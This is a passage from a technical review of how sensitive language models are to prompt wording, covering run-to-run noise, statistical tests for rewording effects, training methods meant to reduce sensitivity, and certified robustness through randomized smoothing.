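*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, explains why. The order of a chip's calculations depends on the hardware and on how many requests it is processing at once. A different order changes the rounding, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When Thinking Machines Lab used software whose results don't depend on the number of requests, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8.

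The variation can affect benchmark scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy fluctuated by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), the standard deviation of accuracy in those tests was as high as nine percentage points.

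Greedy decoding is repeatable, but it can make a model look more sensitive to wording than sampling would. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another when its answers are sampled. The average difference is 10 points. With greedy decoding, the model is always right under the first wording and always wrong under the second, so the difference is 100 points. *GYROval* quotes a similar warning from the statistician Evan Miller that lowering the temperature may move the variation between repeated runs into the differences between prompts.

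That 100-point difference is real for a product that uses greedy decoding. Testers should therefore use the same temperature as the product, and measure the noise at that setting instead of assuming it is zero.

### Repeating the original prompt

The most direct control is to run the original prompt as many times as there are rewordings. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks on a single run of the original prompt and 50% under all five rewordings. If it solves 59% on all five runs of the original, then 31 of the 40 points would have been lost without any rewording, and the other nine may be due to rewording.

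For open-ended text, a full test with ten rewordings might go like this:

1. Run each rewording five times. Run the original 50 times and divide the responses at random into ten groups of five, which serve as ten "rewordings" with identical text.
2. Score all the responses with the same judge and instructions, without telling it which prompt produced which response, and score some twice to measure the judge's own noise.
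3. For each request, average the five scores for each rewording and for each group of repeats. Compare the spread of the ten rewordings with the spread of the ten groups. If they are about the same, the test has found no effect of wording.
4. To estimate the worst case, use some of the runs to find the lowest-scoring wording, then take its score from the other runs. The wording may have come last partly through bad luck, and fresh runs remove that bias.
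5. Calculate an interval by drawing requests at random with replacement, recomputing every result, and repeating this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Keep all the runs for a request together, since a hard request lowers every version's score.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. In the kettle example, the expected gap between 11 equally good prompts falls from 32 points with one run each to 14 with five runs and 6 with 25. The repeats must therefore be averaged over as many runs as the rewordings.

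This test is expensive. A hundred requests would need 10,000 responses, half of them for the control. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find where the variation lies before spending the rest of the budget. Leaving out the terms for temperature and for different judges, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score is roughly

Var = σ²_item/*N* + σ²_wording/*V* + σ²_item×wording/(*NV*) + σ²_run/(*NVR*)

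with *N* items, *V* wordings and *R* runs of each. Repeats reduce only the last term, which is usually already small because it is divided by all three numbers. On MMLU, spending two thirds of the budget on repeats gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spreading it over more questions and wordings. That advice applies to averages. For a minimum, every noisy score has a chance of becoming the result, so repeats are much more valuable.

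### Tests for an effect of wording

Comparing two spreads by eye can mislead, and several recent papers offer formal tests. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) designed one for free text in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. The tester collects *k* responses to the original prompt and *k* to the edited one, then uses embeddings to measure how similar the original responses are to each other and how similar they are to the edited prompt's responses. If the edit has no effect, the two sets of similarities should have similar distributions. The statistic *T* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those distributions.

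To find out how large *T* could be by chance, a program shuffles all 2*k* responses, divides them into two new groups and calculates *T* again. After *B* shuffles,

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with *T* at least as large as the real one) / (1 + *B*)

A small *p* means that the edit shifted the responses by more than run-to-run variation would explain, not that the responses got worse. With enough responses, the test could also detect a shift too small for any user to notice. A tester who has quality scores can shuffle those instead and use the difference in average score as *T*.

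*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) reports that ordinary tests often find a significant change in responses even after an edit that doesn't affect the prompt's meaning. It proposes testing whether the response to a new prompt falls outside the range that equivalent prompts produce, with a tolerance that the tester chooses. This is useful for deciding whether a prompt differs from harmless rewordings, but it uses the model's existing sensitivity to wording as the baseline, so it can't show whether that sensitivity is too high.

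Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why both kinds of comparison matter. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and changed 14.1% of its answers when they paraphrased a single sentence, so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect bias.

They also ran a repeated-prompt control on two Llama 3.1 models, using 100 medical cases and three yes-or-no questions about treatment. Each model answered every version ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Extensive rewrites in uncertain language and in colourful language each changed the answers by more than sampling noise on every question for both models, but removing the patient's gender never did.

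The effect of the edit exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it was no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. This suggests that paraphrasing also has an effect beyond sampling noise. However, the two comparisons used different statistics, and Yang and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the difference between their results that explains.

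Standard significance tests can find differences that don't exist if they treat responses to the same rewording as independent. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had models play shoppers and say whether they would buy a product. They wrote 50 versions of a message about sneakers and divided them into two sets, which should have been equally persuasive. Two common tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test, still found a "significant" difference more than 80% of the time in some set-ups, when the rate should have been 5%. A wording that appealed to one simulated shopper tended to appeal to the others too, so 50 shoppers provided much less evidence than 50 independent responses would have.

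To solve this, they first average over the shoppers, which leaves one difference for each pair of wordings, and then flip the signs of these differences at random to see what chance would produce. They found that using 20 wordings with five runs each detected real differences much more often than using five wordings with 20 runs each. This is partly because five differences have only 32 possible combinations of signs. The smallest two-sided *p*-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, so five wordings can hardly ever reach the usual threshold of 0.05, and a tester needs at least six.

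Pairing results by question makes any of these comparisons more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models with accuracy near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems must differ by about 11 points to be told apart when each is run once and the results are unpaired. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging several runs lowers this to 2 to 4 points. Wang compares models, but the method works equally well for two wordings, because each problem's difficulty affects both.

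Studies with enough repeats disagree about the effect of wording. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, mostly because some prompts changed the approach, such as by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. A paraphrase, a reordered version and a version with typos all scored about the same as the original. Variation between runs of the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas.

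*When Stability Fails* (2026) found the opposite pattern when models had to pick out important genes from experimental data. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave very stable results, but two similar prompts led to different selections. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, which may justify some of the difference in selections, but run-to-run noise can't explain it.

### Choosing between the mean, a percentile and the minimum

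The mean score over rewordings suits most comparisons between models. It estimates how well a model will do for a user who phrases a request in one of the tested ways, and noise affects it least. It doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks, so it needs to be reported with a measure of spread.

A low percentile, such as the score that 90% of wordings exceed, describes the experience of unlucky users. Unlike the minimum, it doesn't keep falling as the tester adds wordings, and with enough wordings, one garbled paraphrase has little effect on it. But estimating it takes many wordings. Eleven random wordings have only a 43% chance of including one from the worst 5%, and it takes 59 to raise that chance to 95%. Each wording also needs several runs, because otherwise many of the lowest scores will be low only by chance.

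The minimum score makes sense when one failure would be serious, or when the wordings form a short, fixed list, such as a product's built-in templates. With a fixed list, the tester can check every wording users will encounter. Either way, the tester should report the number of wordings and runs.

For ordinary users, the list of possible wordings is practically endless. If *T* is the set of tested wordings, *S* is the set of all equivalent ones, and *s*(*x*) is the model's true average score on wording *x*, then

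min over *T* of *s*(*x*) ≥ min over *S* of *s*(*x*)

because the worst wording in *S* may not be in *T*. A sampled minimum is therefore only an upper bound on the true worst case.

This holds for true averages, but a tester has only estimates. Untested wordings can make the measured minimum too high, noise tends to make it too low, and single runs don't show which error is larger. The 9.38% for Llama-2-70B-chat could therefore be above or below its true worst case. Repeated runs reduce the error from noise, but the error from untested wordings can be reduced only by searching for worse ones.

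Identifying which wording is best or worst is harder still. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts on five random samples of questions, using greedy decoding. Even with 200 questions per sample, three to five different prompts came first across the five samples, depending on the model and benchmark. They suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the average score minus a penalty for variation between samples. In their tests, this did better than choosing by average score in some settings and worse in others, so it does not replace the need for a larger sample.

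## Ways to make generation less sensitive to wording

A developer who can't predict which wording will work best can try to make the wording matter less. Some methods are applied when the model is used, such as cleaning up the prompt or combining several answers. Others train the model further.

### Cleaning up the prompt

The remedy that takes the least compute is a program that converts different versions of a prompt into one standard form before the model reads them. If two versions become identical, greedy decoding gives them the same output, apart from rounding effects. For example, a line of code could strip the extra quotation marks that hurt Llama 3.1 8B's performance so much in Brittlebench, without an extra call to the model.

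The program must remove only details that don't affect the meaning. Removing extra spaces is harmless in a question about a kettle, but it can break Python code, which uses indentation to group lines. A dictionary-based spelling checker would fix "reveiw", but it would miss "casual" typed for "causal" and might wrongly change a surname or a variable name.

Rewriting prompts into a standard wording takes a language model, so each answer needs two calls. Xie and colleagues found that stable prompts tended to contain specialist terms and explicit instructions. This suggests that "Summarise this product review in one sentence" would be a better standard form than "Give me the gist of this". But the finding is only an association, so adding these features to a prompt may not make it stable. A program can also search for a high-scoring prompt. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond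 Magic Words* that most such searches optimise accuracy on one exact wording and seldom test paraphrases of it.

The rewriting model can be brittle too. If it turns two versions of a request into different standard forms, the variation remains. If it misinterprets a request, the answer will be wrong however capable the model that answers it is. When Cao and colleagues had each model rewrite prompts for its own use, scores fell. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) also found that scores fell for three models they had fine-tuned, with the average roughly halving.

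### Combining several answers

A program can instead send the model several wordings of the question and return the most common answer. This would raise Model B's score from 80% to 100%, because it fails each task under only one of five wordings. Model A would stay at 80%, because it fails the same two tasks under every wording.

With two labels and an independent 80% chance of being right under each wording, a majority vote over five wordings is right 94% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the vote is right just 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on hard items. Voting also works when the final answer is a number, and there the right answer can win with less than half the votes because wrong numbers often differ. Voting takes five calls per answer, plus at least one to write the rewordings.

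Picking the most common answer doesn't work for free text, because five good summaries of the kettle review would all be worded differently and get one vote each. One option is to return the draft that is most similar, on average, to the others. With the three kettle summaries and the word-overlap score F1, the first accurate summary has the highest average, 0.45. But the false one, in which the shop takes the kettle back, averages 0.41, higher than the other accurate one at 0.32. If two of the drafts were false and similarly worded, one of them could easily be chosen.

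A model can also read the drafts and either choose one or write a new answer based on them. Fu and Barez tested both on RobustAlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini judging each response against one from GPT-4. The table gives win rates in percent and the number of calls implied by their set-up.

| Method | Calls per answer | Llama-3-8B, average | Llama-3-8B, worst | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral-7B, worst |
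|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 15.39 | 1.44 | 12.62 | 0.01 |
| Rewrite the prompt, then answer | 2 | 6.74 | 1.00 | 7.40 | 0.00 |
| Write four drafts, then choose one | 5 | 15.22 | 1.01 | 12.25 | 1.85 |
| Two rounds of four drafts | 8 | 12.19 | 0.00 | 8.18 | 0.00 |

None of the methods raised the average for either of the smaller models, but choosing among drafts raised it for the larger Llama-2-13B, from 13.24% to 14.81%, though on only 40 requests. Fu and Barez suggest that the larger model is better at comparing drafts. If so, current models might benefit more. The four drafts came from the same prompt with different random seeds, so this test shows little about combining answers to different wordings.

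A third option is Cao and colleagues' method of averaging next-token probabilities across wordings, which did not reliably improve the responses.

### Training on varied instructions

Combining answers requires extra computation for every request, whereas training is done once. The simplest approach is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the same examples in several wordings.

Sadrieh fine-tuned models on 48 datasets and tested them on new examples from those datasets and on 11 other datasets with unfamiliar tasks and templates. The main score was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that an output and a reference answer share in the same order. Scores here range from 0 to 100.

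Training Llama 3.2 1B on several templates instead of one raised its worst-template score by 19 points on familiar tasks and templates (from 47.2 to 66.2), but by only 3.5 on unfamiliar ones (from 27.4 to 30.9). For Qwen3-0.6B, the gains were 16 and 6 points. The familiar and unfamiliar sets contain different tasks, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but much of the benefit seems to come from having seen the templates before. This makes the method more useful for a product with a fixed list of templates than for one whose users write their own prompts.

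Using more templates generally helped, with diminishing returns. Choosing good ones was difficult because the two small models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets.

In Fu and Barez's tests on open-ended requests, adding 10,000 paraphrased requests to the training data raised the worst-case score by 0.3 to 2.5 points. The average score fell for two of the three models and barely changed for the third.

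### What a consistency loss compares

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy (CE), the negative log probability that the model gives to the right answer. Consistency training adds a penalty for responding differently to two equivalent prompts, *x* and *x*′:

Loss = CE(*x*, *y*) + CE(*x*′, *y*) + λ × JS(*p*, *p*′)

Here *y* is the right answer, *p* and *p*′ are the model's probabilities under the two prompts, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With *m* as the average of *p* and *p*′,

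JS(*p*, *p*′) = ½ Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*m*(*v*)) + ½ Σᵥ *p*′(*v*) log(*p*′(*v*)/*m*(*v*))

For a single label, this compares two short lists of probabilities. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other. The divergence is 0.063, so training still pulls the two together even though the chosen label is the same. If the model gave "positive" a probability of only 0.1 under both wordings, the divergence would be zero even if "positive" were the correct label. The cross-entropy terms are meant to prevent such errors.

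For a whole sequence, a method called PPCL first averages the model's predictions over all *n* tokens of the reference response:

*p̄*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σₜ *p*(· | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

It then computes JS(*p̄*(*x*), *p̄*(*x*′)), which compares the overall mix of predicted tokens and so ignores their order. Suppose the model predicts "lid" at one position and "switch" at another under one wording, and the reverse under the other. The averages are the same, so there is no penalty, even though the two sentences could give different parts of the kettle as the cause of the fault. Comparing the predictions position by position would detect the difference.

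A second weakness would remain because the model is given the reference response's earlier tokens at every step instead of its own. As Sadrieh points out, this hides how differences build up during generation, so a model can have a low loss and still write two very different responses.

The penalty also transfers poorly. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), PPCL gave the two Llama models the lowest divergence of any method on familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on unfamiliar ones. Training on varied templates without a consistency penalty had already cut the divergence on familiar tasks to between a half and a fifth of its original level.

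A related method, CoIN, instead adds a training penalty that pulls together the hidden states for different wordings of the same example and pushes apart those for different examples. By default, the penalty applies at the last token of the answer, and its effect nearly vanished at the last token of the prompt, where generation starts. When Sadrieh moved the penalty to that point, the hidden states lined up as intended, but the ROUGE-L score fell by 0.4 points for one model and 4.4 for the other, and the outputs were no more stable. This is direct evidence that bringing hidden states closer together doesn't by itself reduce sensitivity, which was also the main doubt about Liu and Chu's account.

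### Adversarial changes to hidden states

Training on the worst paraphrase of each request might help most, but Cao and colleagues found that the worst one is very hard to identify. Fu and Barez looked for it in the hidden states of Llama-2-13b-chat, using 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. They measured how far each paraphrase's hidden state at the middle layer was from the original's. The worst paraphrase was farther from the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other, and greater distance tended to go with greater loss of quality (rank correlation 0.36).

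This is a weak signal because GPT-4 wrote all ten paraphrases, so they may resemble each other more than any of them resembles the original. It would be fairer to compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the other nine paraphrases' distances from it.

Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), doesn't write paraphrases at all. It adds a list of numbers δ to the hidden states at one layer and alternates between two steps:

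1. With the model fixed, find the largest δ that keeps the loss on the reference response within ε of its original value: maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |*J*(δ) − *J*(0)| ≤ ε.
2. With δ fixed, train the model to minimise *J*(δ), so that it still produces the reference response.

The limit in step 1 is meant to preserve the request's meaning. It assumes that a true paraphrase barely changes the loss, but the paraphrases that matter most raise it. The model already handles shifts within the limit fairly well, so step 2 has little to correct. Ordinary latent adversarial training (LAT) instead limits the size of δ and looks for the shift that raises the loss most.

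All the models in the table learned from preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers. The consistency method here trained a model to answer one wording of a prompt with the response it gave to another. Scores are percentage win rates on RobustAlpacaEval.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B, average | Llama-3-8B, worst | Llama-3-8B, best | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral-7B, worst | Mistral-7B, best |
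|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.39 | 1.44 | 47.24 | 12.62 | 0.01 | 43.62 |
| Added paraphrases | 13.75 | 1.77 | 39.78 | 12.38 | 1.64 | 44.33 |
| Consistency | 11.64 | 3.09 | 37.76 | 10.50 | 1.00 | 42.85 |
| LAT | 14.98 | 2.04 | 45.23 | 12.06 | 1.38 | 37.32 |
| LAP | 15.48 | 1.99 | 49.79 | 14.05 | 1.59 | 41.93 |

LAP had the highest average for both models, but by only 0.09 points for Llama-3-8B. The gap between LAP's best and worst cases widened for Llama-3-8B and narrowed for Mistral-7B. The consistency method had the highest worst-case score on Llama-3-8B, but lowered the average by almost four points.

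Fu and Barez report that LAP improved worst-case scores by about 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. With 100 requests, a single request can change the worst-case score by up to one point, so the gains of 0.55 and 1.58 points in the table could come from one or two requests. The 4-point gain was for Llama-2-13B on 40 requests, where two requests could account for all of it. LAP's worst-case score on Llama-3-8B was 1.99% in one experiment and 4.98% in another, and Fu and Barez don't explain the difference. That three-point difference is more than five times LAP's gain over ordinary fine-tuning for the same model.

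LAP needs no paraphrases for training and no extra calls when the model is in use, and scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour better-rated responses, Llama-3-8B averaged 31.53% with LAP and 24.61% without it. But the worst-case score was only 0.29 points higher with LAP, while the best case was ten points higher, so the model became better on average but more sensitive to wording.

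### Penalising the part that drifts most

A summary can stay almost the same and still get one crucial fact wrong. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called S2R2 to catch this. It splits the outputs for the original and edited inputs into segments, mainly at punctuation marks, and represents each segment by the average of its tokens' hidden states. It then matches the two sets of segments to minimize the total cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity), so it can match segments even when their order has changed.

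If *d*ᵤ is the drift of segment *u* and there are *U* segments, the penalty is

(1/*U*) Σᵤ *d*ᵤ + (1/β) log Σᵤ exp(β*d*ᵤ)

The first term is the average drift, and the second is close to the largest drift when β is high. With three segments and β = 10, the penalty is 0.71 if each segment drifts by 0.3. If two drift by 0.1 and the third by 0.7, the average is still 0.3 but the penalty is 1.00.

S2R2 also limits how much fine-tuning changes the model. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and it penalises large values in those matrices.

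According to the description of S2R2, training computes both sets of hidden states while the model reads the same reference summary, but the pseudocode has the model generate two outputs. If the description is right, S2R2 shares PPCL's weakness of never penalising false statements that the model would write on its own.

Li and colleagues tested three models on news and biomedical summaries. They edited the source articles rather than the instructions, by adding typos and deleting words, substituting synonyms, or paraphrasing. The table compares S2R2 on paraphrased articles with SMART, the stronger of two earlier methods on most measures. The change in meaning is one minus BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure how similar the summaries of the original and edited articles are. Lower is better for every measure in the table.

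| Model and dataset | ROUGE-L change, SMART | ROUGE-L change, S2R2 | Change in meaning, SMART | Change in meaning, S2R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, CNN/DailyMail | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| BART-base, XSum | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| T5-base, PubMed | 5.2% | Not given | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed | 22.2% | 9.0% | 0.73 | 0.84 |

S2R2 was meant to keep the meaning steadier, but it did so in only two of the four cases. It kept ROUGE-L steadier in every case where the paper gives a figure. The paper also reports that S2R2's average ROUGE-L change on CNN/DailyMail was 81% smaller than SMART's, but that average seems to let gains cancel losses. Averaging the sizes of the three changes gives a reduction of about 60%, from 0.65% to 0.26%, and both figures are tiny.

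The T5 results are odd. Typos changed ROUGE-L by 32% under S2R2, compared with 5% under SMART. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the drop may reflect valid rewording of the summaries. But by their own measure, typos changed only about 8% of the words in S2R2's summaries, so rewording is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

The method transferred to new datasets. When BART-base was trained on news and then summarised biomedical papers, a combined instability score was 0.19 with S2R2 and 0.33 with SMART. Change in meaning makes up four fifths of that score. The tests used the same kinds of edit that the method is designed to train on, so they don't show whether it works on new kinds. The paper reports no worst-case scores and no separate results for the segment penalty and the LoRA limit, so either could be responsible for the gains.

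### Merging updates from different wordings

Sadrieh's own method changes how training combines information from different wordings. For each example, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each parameter. Different templates often produce opposite adjustments to the same parameter. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates gave opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

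Prompt-TIES handles this by first discarding the smallest 20% of each template's adjustments. Then, for each parameter, it picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three templates' adjustments to a parameter are +0.6, +0.3 and −0.5, an ordinary average gives +0.13, while Prompt-TIES gives +0.45. Prompt-DARE is a variant that discards a random 20% and scales up the rest.

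The table shows results on the 11 unfamiliar datasets. Variance is calculated on each example's score across templates, leaving out examples the model never got right. The first row uses the first template of each dataset.

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, worst template | Llama 3.2 1B, variance | Qwen3-0.6B, average | Qwen3-0.6B, worst template | Qwen3-0.6B, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
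| One template | 48.1 | 27.4 | 0.149 | 52.1 | 37.9 | 0.133 |
| Several, shuffled | 52.2 | 30.9 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 44.1 | 0.124 |
| Several, one per batch | 54.0 | 36.9 | 0.115 | 53.9 | 41.6 | 0.124 |
| PPCL | 52.1 | 37.1 | 0.124 | 51.1 | 35.6 | 0.143 |
| CoIN | 51.0 | 38.4 | 0.119 | 54.5 | 41.3 | 0.130 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 30.4 | 0.067 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 0.056 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 | 33.1 | 0.063 | 54.0 | 44.1 | 0.056 |

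Merging roughly halved the variance, the largest reduction of any of these training methods, but barely improved results on the worst template. The variance on a single request probably matters more to a user than a template's average over a whole dataset, which no user sees.

The reduction depends on the metric, however. Sadrieh also scored the models by which of the listed answers they assigned the highest probability. By that measure, the variance for Llama 3.2 1B was 0.165 with shuffled templates, 0.151 with Prompt-TIES and 0.163 with Prompt-DARE, and for Qwen3-0.6B it hardly changed. Sadrieh prefers ROUGE-L because it scores what the model writes, which is reasonable, but a method that made the model's choices much more stable should have reduced the variance on both metrics.

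The advantage also disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. LoRA may be the cause, because its small matrices may not share a common set of directions that can be merged number by number. The test tasks mostly called for short answers and the edits included no typos, so the method is untested on essays and noisy prompts.

### Which gains survive a common test

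*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) tested several methods on the same eight models, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the same 52 tasks. All the tasks were classification or multiple choice, and the edits changed only formatting, such as capitals, separators and the style of option labels. The baseline was a prompt with two worked examples. The table shows on how many models each method significantly reduced the spread (the gap between the best and worst of ten formats).

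| Method | Extra cost | Models with less spread | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Almost none | 6 of 8 | Higher on all eight |
| Template ensemble | One call per format | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| LoRA on varied formats | Training | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Batch calibration corrects a format's bias towards particular labels. For each label, it averages the model's log probability over a batch of examples, then subtracts this average from the label's log probability in each prediction. If a format makes "positive" more likely for every review, the correction removes that bias. Batch calibration assumes that the labels are about equally common. When 90% of the examples had the same label, its average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the uncorrected baseline at 2.7. The method can't be applied to an essay, which has no list of labels to correct.

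A template ensemble averages the label probabilities over several formats, and Seleznyov and colleagues found that one bad format could lower the average. LoRA training on varied formats made the models more accurate but no less sensitive. The gain depended on suitable data, since training on an outside dataset left accuracy below the baseline. Adding a consistency loss gave worse results than training on varied formats alone.

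Seleznyov and colleagues also compared written answers with answers read from the option probabilities of the same models. In all eight models, the written answers were more sensitive to format. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation between formats was about 16 points for written answers and 1.5 for probabilities. *Flaw or Artifact?* found the opposite for Gemma-2, perhaps because it used an LLM judge to score the written answers, while Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match.

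Sadrieh and Štefánik similarly compared training methods, but under much larger changes of wording. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of the average score. PPCL and CoIN rarely beat simply training on several templates.

The best way to schedule those templates is unclear. Sadrieh and Štefánik got the most reliable worst-case gains by using one template per batch, but Sadrieh had recommended shuffling them in an earlier thesis. The two studies share most of their data and all four models, though the thesis used a narrower set of training templates. Their results also conflict on whether varied templates help the worst case at all. For Llama 3.1 8B, shuffling raised the worst-template score from 49.5 to 52.3 in the thesis but lowered it from 51.9 to 45.8 in the later paper.

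The most repeatable benefit of training on varied prompts is a higher average score, at least when the training data suits the task. The spread of scores across wordings shrinks less consistently, and none of the methods has been convincingly shown to improve worst-case results on open-ended text.

### Stable for the wrong reason

A model could become insensitive to wording by giving every prompt the same reply. Cross-entropy normally prevents this, but not if the consistency penalty is too heavy. When Sadrieh and Štefánik raised PPCL's weight λ from 0.1 to 10 on Qwen3-0.6B, the worst-template score rose from 34.9 to 36.7, but the average fell from 50.9 to 49.5. At λ = 100, the average fell to 35.3 and the worst-template score to 11.0.

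A model can also become consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time. Sadrieh examined six examples on which a model trained with shuffled templates had been especially unstable. With Prompt-TIES, four of the six got the same answer under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

Sadrieh's variance measure leaves out examples that are never solved, so that consistent failure doesn't count as stability. This exclusion doesn't fully work when training changes which examples are left out. Suppose a model solves one example under every wording and another under half of them. Their variances are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. If training makes the model fail the second example every time, that example is left out and the average falls to zero. The model then looks perfectly stable, even though its accuracy has dropped from 75% to 50%. Comparing models on a fixed set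 of examples would avoid this.

The hardest failure to notice comes from training pairs that aren't really equivalent. Dong and colleagues' blog-post prompts set different lengths, so consistency training on them would teach the model to ignore the length limit. S2R2's tests delete words from an article, which can remove a "not" or a dose and so change the correct summary. LAP shifts hidden states rather than text, so nobody can read the result to check whether it still represents the same request.

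CoIN offers partial protection because it pushes apart prompts that need different answers. But those prompts contain different examples, such as two reviews, so the model doesn't learn from them that "in one sentence" and "in three sentences" are different instructions for the same review.

Testers can check for this failure by adding pairs of prompts that differ by a word or two but need different outputs. For the kettle review, one prompt might ask what the buyer liked and the other what the buyer disliked. A model that has learned to ignore small differences might answer both with "It boils fast and looks good". Its consistency score would be perfect, but its second answer would be wrong.

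## What can be guaranteed

None of these training methods comes with a proof that the model is robust. A model can pass every consistency test and still fail on a wording that nobody tried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are more than 10^17 ways to replace three words of a 20-word review, so a tester can check almost none of them.

Failing to find a damaging edit doesn't guarantee that a model is robust. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* that a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is, and that stronger attacks have overturned many earlier claims of robustness.

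Certified robustness is a proof that no edit up to a stated size can change the output in a stated way. For a classifier *f* and a text *x*, the proof usually shows that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every text *x*′ within *r* edits of *x*, where *r* is called the certified radius. Language models are too large for most proofs that analyse the network itself, so researchers mainly use randomized smoothing, which needs only the model's outputs.

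### Voting over masked copies

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure for text. A program makes many copies of the input and masks random words in each. The model classifies every copy, and the program returns the most common label. Voting over several wordings can also make answers more reliable, but random masking lets us calculate how far an edit could shift the vote.

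Suppose the input has 20 words, each copy keeps two of them, and 80% of the copies get the correct label. There are C(20, 2) = 190 ways to choose the two words. If someone changes *d* words of the input, a copy that keeps none of the changed words is exactly the same as before, so its label can't change. The share of copies that could change is therefore

1 − C(20 − *d*, 2) / C(20, 2)

In the worst case, all of these copies had the correct label and now get a wrong one.

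| Words changed | Copies that could change | Correct vote, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 51.6% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 43.2% |

The correct label keeps its majority after any three replacements, whatever the new words are. With four replacements, this simple bound no longer guarantees a majority, although the label might still keep it.

The guarantee applies to the vote, so the same model's answer from a single pass over the full text could still change. The guarantee also holds for wrong labels, because it only ensures that the label stays the same.

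Keeping more words would make each copy easier to classify but weaken the guarantee. If each copy kept ten words, a single changed word would appear in half the copies, and an 80% vote would guarantee nothing. When copies keep only a few words, many of them mislead the model. For example, a copy of the kettle review that kept only "looks" and "good" would seem like praise. Zhang and colleagues had the language model Alpaca fill in the masked words before classifying each copy, which increased the share of texts with a certified correct label.

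A program could classify all 190 copies in this example, but longer texts have far too many, so it has to estimate the vote from a random sample. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sampled copies get the correct label. The lower 95% confidence bound on the true vote is about 78%, and subtracting 28.4 points leaves less than half, so the guarantee for three words is lost. If 3,200 of 4,000 copies get the correct label, the bound is about 79%, just enough to keep the guarantee. The certificate still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong because the sample was unrepresentative.

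Some methods get a larger radius by assuming that the affected copies were no more likely than average to have the correct label. In the example, four changed words could then lower the correct label's share by at most 0.8 × 36.8, or 29.5 points, leaving a majority of 50.5%. But the correct votes may have depended on the changed words, so the guarantee covers the fourth word only if the assumption holds.

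*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by having a language model select the most important words first. Its certified radius counts changes to this shortened text. An edit to the original could also change which words the model selects, which the radius doesn't account for.

### Covering insertions and deletions

The masking proof compares two texts position by position. Adding "Honestly" to the start of the kettle review shifts every later word by one position, so a method that counts replacements treats nearly the whole text as changed.

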